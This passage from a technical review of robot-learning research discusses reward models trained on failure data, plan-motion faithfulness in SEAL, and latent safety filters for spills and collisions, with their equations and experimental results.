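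The biggest reservation is that the same simulator served as the robot's world and predicted what would happen there, so the predictions were essentially perfect. In effect, the robot got up to ten attempts at each step and kept the first that GPT-4o accepted. A real robot would have to rely on a world model or a simulated copy of its surroundings, and both make mistakes, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for real kitchens. Speed could also be a problem. Sampling and checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds per action step on average, but each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds in the background.

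Wu and colleagues describe the mismatch between plan and motion as a lack of "faithfulness", a term from research on whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. SEAL selects motions that agree with the written plan, without testing whether the plan caused them. It also doesn't check whether the plan is what the person wanted, or how the robot got to the result. GPT-4o receives images from the start of the task and the end of the step, so a robot that bumps into a bowl on its way to the soup could still pass.

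### Do reward models need more failures?

General-purpose reward models are meant to score a whole video of a robot doing any task against a written instruction. In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that today's models give scores that are too high because they have learned mostly from successes.

The researchers tested three reward models on recordings from RoboArena, a project in which several sites run pretrained policies on real robots and people score each attempt from 0 to 100. The test covered 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score the frames of a video in shuffled order. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress. For every pair of attempts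 that people had scored differently, the researchers checked whether each reward model ranked the two in the same order as people had.

On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed on 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The tool-use figure is less certain because it comes from 47 tasks, versus 427 for pick-and-place. Scoring too low and scoring too high both reduce these percentages, so the evidence that the models are too generous comes mainly from individual videos. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. The usual test for reward models wouldn't reveal this problem, because it only measures whether scores rise steadily during a successful demonstration.

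The researchers then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on the hardest ones. Accuracy on those tasks improved only when the prompt also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt, which raised accuracy by about 10% even for tool use and pouring. To get these scores, the researchers had GVL rate each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with a person's preference between the two.

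So the most successful prompt added human judgment as well as failures. The researchers also didn't test equally detailed examples of good behaviour, so it's unclear whether failures in particular made the difference. Because the examples came from the same tasks as the test, the gains don't show how well failure data would help on a new task.

Tian and colleagues respond to several objections, including that the models lack information about force and touch. They reply that people judged the same behaviour well without those signals, which is convincing as an explanation of the gap between people and models. Another objection is that developers could measure a model's uncertainty instead of collecting dangerous failures. They answer that data containing only good behaviour make it very hard to estimate how often a model wrongly approves bad behaviour. This seems right, but it supports having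 some failures to test on, not necessarily training on huge numbers of them.

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) start from what looks like the opposite premise, that failed attempts are "abundant" in large robot datasets, but they consider these attempts hard to label. Developers can assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1 in a successful demonstration, but not in a failed attempt, where the robot might get halfway, drop the object and start again. During training, the team's reward model, Robometer, instead compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and learns which is better, so nobody has to score the failure moment by moment. The full training set contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures.

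Liang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes it had never seen. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without real failures raised this to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. Failure data therefore helped, as Tian and colleagues would expect, but the comparisons helped more. In a smaller simulated test, the failures helped more. Comparisons raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.74, and failures raised it to 0.92. Failure data weren't enough by themselves, since a network without a pretrained vision-language model scored only 0.01 in the unseen scenes after training on the same million recordings.

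Better rankings also improved robots' performance. With Robometer providing the rewards, a real arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% after about 45 minutes of practice. With a rival reward model, it reached only 55%, partly because that model often rewarded the robot for moving the wrong object.

The two papers disagree less than "scarce" and "abundant" suggest. Tian and colleagues accept that robots fail all the time in routine use. They object that laboratories and companies discard the recordings or keep them private, and they mainly want this to stop. Liang and colleagues took their examples of failure from automated robot runs and from datasets built for failure detection, the kinds of sources Tian and colleagues want more of. They also cite the position paper with approval and call for more carefully curated failure data.

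The remaining difference is over how useful existing recordings are. Robometer shows that they help a lot in detecting obvious failures, such as a dropped marker, but it provides less evidence about attempts that finish the task badly. Its training comparisons largely separate success from failure, the right task from the wrong one, or normal video from rewound video, so a robot that delivers a bag of crushed crisps could count as a success. Human judgments of such cases seem to be scarce. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss rare or subtle failures, and they did not train it to recognise safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate safety output, which would need its own safety labels.

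## 2024 to 2026: preventing spills and other failures that are hard to define

Bajcsy's lab leaves safety to a separate filter instead of building it into a reward model. Reachability analysis can compute when the filter must step in, but engineers have to supply three things: a list of quantities that describes the situation, equations for how each action changes them, and a formula for failure. All three are easy for a car near an obstacle. The quantities are the car's position and heading, its equations of motion are simple, and failure means a distance of zero from the obstacle. For an opened bag of sweets, the list would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, and nobody has good equations for how they move together. The computation needed for an exact answer also grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Classical safety filters therefore mostly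 prevented collisions.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura and colleagues replaced all three with learned parts. On a real robot arm, their method had four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot. The researchers used 1,300 recordings of the arm with a bag of Skittles: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets.
2. Label the images in which sweets have already spilled, and train a classifier on the matching latent states. Its output is the margin ℓ(z), which is positive for a safe latent state z and negative for a failure.
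3. Use reinforcement learning to compute a safety value for each latent state. This happens inside the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't spill anything while it learns. The same training produces a fallback policy, which keeps the value as high as it can.
4. While the robot works, predict the latent state that would follow the policy's next action. If its value is too low, carry out the fallback action instead.

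The safety value comes from this equation:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)}

The value V is the lower of the current margin and the best value the robot can reach next. The same rule applies to every later state, so V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

In an example with made-up numbers, the robot has just yanked the bag upwards. No sweets have fallen yet, so the margin is 0.5, but every available action leads to a spill with a value of −1. The bag's value is min{0.5, −1} = −1, which puts it in the unsafe set before anything has spilled. A bag at rest has a margin of 1, and holding it safely has a value of 0.8. Its value is min{1, 0.8} = 0.8, so the policy can carry on. Taking the minimum prevents a good finish from making up for an earlier spill, which could happen in ordinary reinforcement learning because it adds up rewards.

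The latent state in the Skittles task contains nearly 100,000 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so the method uses reinforcement learning to approximate one.

### Cars, blocks and sweets

To measure how much the approximation affects safety, Nakamura and colleagues began with a problem that has a known answer, a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle. They chose 250 starting states from which a perfect driver could stay safe. The latent filter, which received only images and the car's heading, kept the car safe from 240 of them. A filter trained in the same way on the car's true position kept it safe from 246. Incomplete data was a bigger problem. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if turning right was the only way to avoid the obstacle.

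In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. Without the filter, a policy trained with a penalty for toppling still toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. The filter cut this to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. An existing method that estimated the probability of failure reduced toppling to 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that the robot left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

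For the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy that lifted the Skittles bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 grasps (about 73%) by itself and in 4 of 15 (about 26%) with the filter. Three of those four spills lost a single sweet. The sample is small, but spills were less frequent and much less severe with the filter. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in total with the filter and one without it, so the filter didn't seem to interfere.

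The researchers then replayed a known unsafe lift under new conditions. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from the usual red bag on a black tablecloth. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the bags as similar, but the world model had not learned how the stiffer ones move.

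They list several limits. The filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, so training needs some unsafe data. Errors in the world model, the classifier and the safety value can combine, so the method has no formal guarantee. Each new safety rule requires a new safety value. The filter also intervenes abruptly, at the last moment. The lab's later papers address most of these problems, but none provides a formal guarantee.

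### Unfamiliar situations

Seo and colleagues illustrate the danger of an overconfident world model with a simulated car that drives into a forbidden region missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the region as safe.

Their method, UNISafe, adds several small networks that each predict the next latent state. If the networks disagree strongly, the prediction is probably unreliable, and UNISafe counts it as a failure. The margin becomes:

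new margin = min{ℓ(z), κ × (threshold − disagreement)}

Here κ is a positive constant. The margin turns negative if the classifier detects a failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold, so the filter uses the safety value to steer the robot away from both. The disagreement score leaves out ordinary randomness, which the networks can all predict correctly. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control an error rate. This limits how often familiar situations trigger a false alarm, but not how many dangerous situations the filter misses.

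In a simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened much more often than the original filter and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. Safe completions rose only from 68% to 72%, so much of the drop in failures came from attempts that ended unfinished instead. Stopping is often better than failing, since a robot can usually try again but can't undo a collapse. UNISafe also failed less often than the original filter when a real arm replayed 50 sequences of moves that had toppled a Jenga tower.

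### Hazards that the cameras don't show

Disagreement can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the robot's observations. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish an estimation gap, where the robot can't tell whether a failure is happening, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a failure afterwards but can't predict it.

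They tested the first case with a pan of wax on a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter with an ordinary colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had a thermal camera succeeded every time.

For the second case, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. An ordinary camera shows the rice only once it is on the plate. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the short action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

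Kim and colleagues also propose a way to find estimation gaps before deployment. They estimate how much of the uncertainty about a safety label an observation removes:

share of uncertainty removed = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation X. For the wax, colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty and thermal images about 80%. Ordinary accuracy differed much less, at 87% for colour and 97% for thermal, partly because most recorded moments were safe, so a classifier could score well by usually predicting "safe".

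A robot may need the extra sensor only during training. For the wax, the researchers trained with thermal images so that the latent state had to represent temperature, then ran the robot with only the colour camera. For the rice, they adjusted the filter's caution to match how often the world model failed to predict spills. Both changes made the robot safer but more cautious. Some of that caution seems unavoidable, because a robot that can't tell whether a bottle is full has to handle an empty one carefully too.

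### Rules chosen while the robot is working

The original filter uses one fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person set a new one by showing the robot an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter compares the latent state of that image with the robot's current latent state and treats close matches as failures. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden outcome, so the filter learns to handle many definitions of failure.

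Raw latent states were a poor measure of similarity. In a simulated driving task, a filter that used them classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues added a small network that had learned from labelled examples which differences mattered, and the figure fell to 8%, compared with 4% for a filter built for one fixed obstacle. The adaptable filter's fallback policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of tests, and the fixed filter's in 90.8%. This doesn't show that adaptability improves safety, because the fixed filter was tested only on the obstacle it had trained on.

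On a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, AnySafe followed new rules more reliably than three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. It also recognised a forbidden area between two of those regions, which none of the fixed filters did. The rules in both tasks were about where something was, so the tests don't show whether an image could convey a rule such as "don't crush this". AnySafe also needs detailed similarity labels, and the researchers tested it only with images like those in the world model's training data.

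Describing a rule in words would often be more convenient than showing the robot an image. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained filters on written rules such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated pick-and-place task, their camera-based filter cut collisions with forbidden objects from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. They didn't run AnySafe, so the results provide little evidence about which approach is better.

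The paper by Tabbara and colleagues bears more directly on the lab's suggestion that vision-language models could label failures in place of people. They tested eleven such models on 500 simulated images. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but detected only 56% of failures. Another model detected 86% but also wrongly flagged 64% of the safe images. Newer models may do better, and a visible spill may be easier to recognise than the slightly displaced objects that counted as failures in this test. For now, people probably still need to check the labels.

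### Smaller corrections

A filter that switches completely to its fallback policy can keep the sweets in the bag by never letting the robot lift it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead look for the smallest change that keeps the action safe. A control barrier function limits how quickly the safety value may fall:

value after the action ≥ α × current value

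The constant α is between 0 and 1. If the bag at rest has a value of 0.8 and α is 0.85, the next action must keep the value at 0.68 or higher. The filter tests thousands of candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. From those that meet the condition, it picks the one closest to the action the policy proposed.

The original safety value was unsuitable for this because its classifier had learned only "safe" and "failed". Its output jumped from one extreme to the other at the boundary, so nearly all actions looked equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the system moves, the steepness of the margin limits the steepness of the safety value. They therefore added a training penalty that makes the margin change gradually, which required no new labels. The safety value had also learned mainly from the fallback policy's cautious actions,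 so it was unreliable for the actions a robot would propose while working. The researchers fixed this by taking half of the training data from a policy that was trying to do the task.

In a simulated driving test, the new filter's corrections were 45% smaller than those of a switching filter that used the same safety value. They were only about 27% smaller than those of the original design, a switching filter that used the old margin, because the smoother margin had made the switching filter's corrections larger.

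The Skittles test showed a clearer benefit. The researchers ran 60 trials per method, from three starting positions. The unfiltered policy lifted the bag without a spill in 38% of trials and spilled in the rest. A switching filter prevented every spill, but success stayed at 38% because the robot stalled instead. The new filter also prevented every spill, and success rose to 80%. With the new filter, the robot stalled only from one starting position, where the filter's corrections sometimes pushed it into situations the policy had not learned to handle.

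### Tests by other groups

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) is the most direct outside test. Cao and Bansal trained the original latent filter and UNISafe on their own tasks, then introduced various errors into the world model. They work at Stanford, but Bansal has written papers with Bajcsy since 2019, according to the Intent Lab's publication list.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it move 1.5 times as fast as the world model expected. Both of the lab's filters reacted too late, and the car crashed. UNISafe's networks disagreed no more inside the slippery area than outside it. They had all learned from the same recordings, so they made the same mistake and gave no warning.

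Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly by comparing the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image after each action. When the two have recently been far apart, the filter evaluates a range of states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them.

They tested this on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, with 480 runs across four filters. The filters had to rescue recorded throws that had missed. Under normal conditions, all four rescued many throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe detected that the motion was unfamiliar and did well. UNISafe did much worse when the camera images arrived about two-thirds of a second late, because each image still looked normal. The best existing filter rescued 50% fewer throws than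 Cao and Bansal's.

UNISafe had the opposite problem in a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a globe past a vase. When the researchers made the world model less accurate, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter, but it flagged so many situations as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled. These results matter for the lab's methods because they show that disagreement can be too sensitive as well as too insensitive. They don't show how often such errors occur in practice, since Cao and Bansal chose the disturbances. Cao and Bansal's filter also can't respond to prediction errors until it observes them, and it has no formal safety guarantee either.

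In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study the opposite mistake, rejecting safe actions. They sort recorded moments into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. Suppose a cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the unsafe action only by rejecting all ten. The "overlap" is the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells. They prove that a filter of this kind must reject at least that share of safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe one.

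They then compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. For each design, they trained a classifier and set it to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Where the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
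| Separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best because the other two designs had lost most of the information about the block. The block was visible in the camera images, but moving it to another part of the maze barely changed the first design's latent state. In the wax and rice experiments, by contrast, the camera images themselves lacked the information. The ball hit a wall in 6% of runs with the separate encoder, compared with 1% or fewer with the other designs and 37% without a filter.

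These figures apply to the maze, not to the lab's own filters, which Mootz and colleagues did not run. Their test filters braked after rejecting an action, whereas the lab's use a learned fallback policy. The proof doesn't set a minimum for the lab's filters either, because they can make different decisions within a cell. Even in the maze, the first design's trained classifier rejected 30% of safe actions, far below its overlap of 96%.

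The comparison still matters to the lab, because its Skittles filter used the first design and UNISafe the second. Measuring the overlap on the lab's own recordings would help show whether its world models also discard details that matter for safety. But training a separate encoder only on labelled spills would do little to make it keep information about other hazards, so it might be a poor fit for a filter like AnySafe, whose rules can change while the robot is working.
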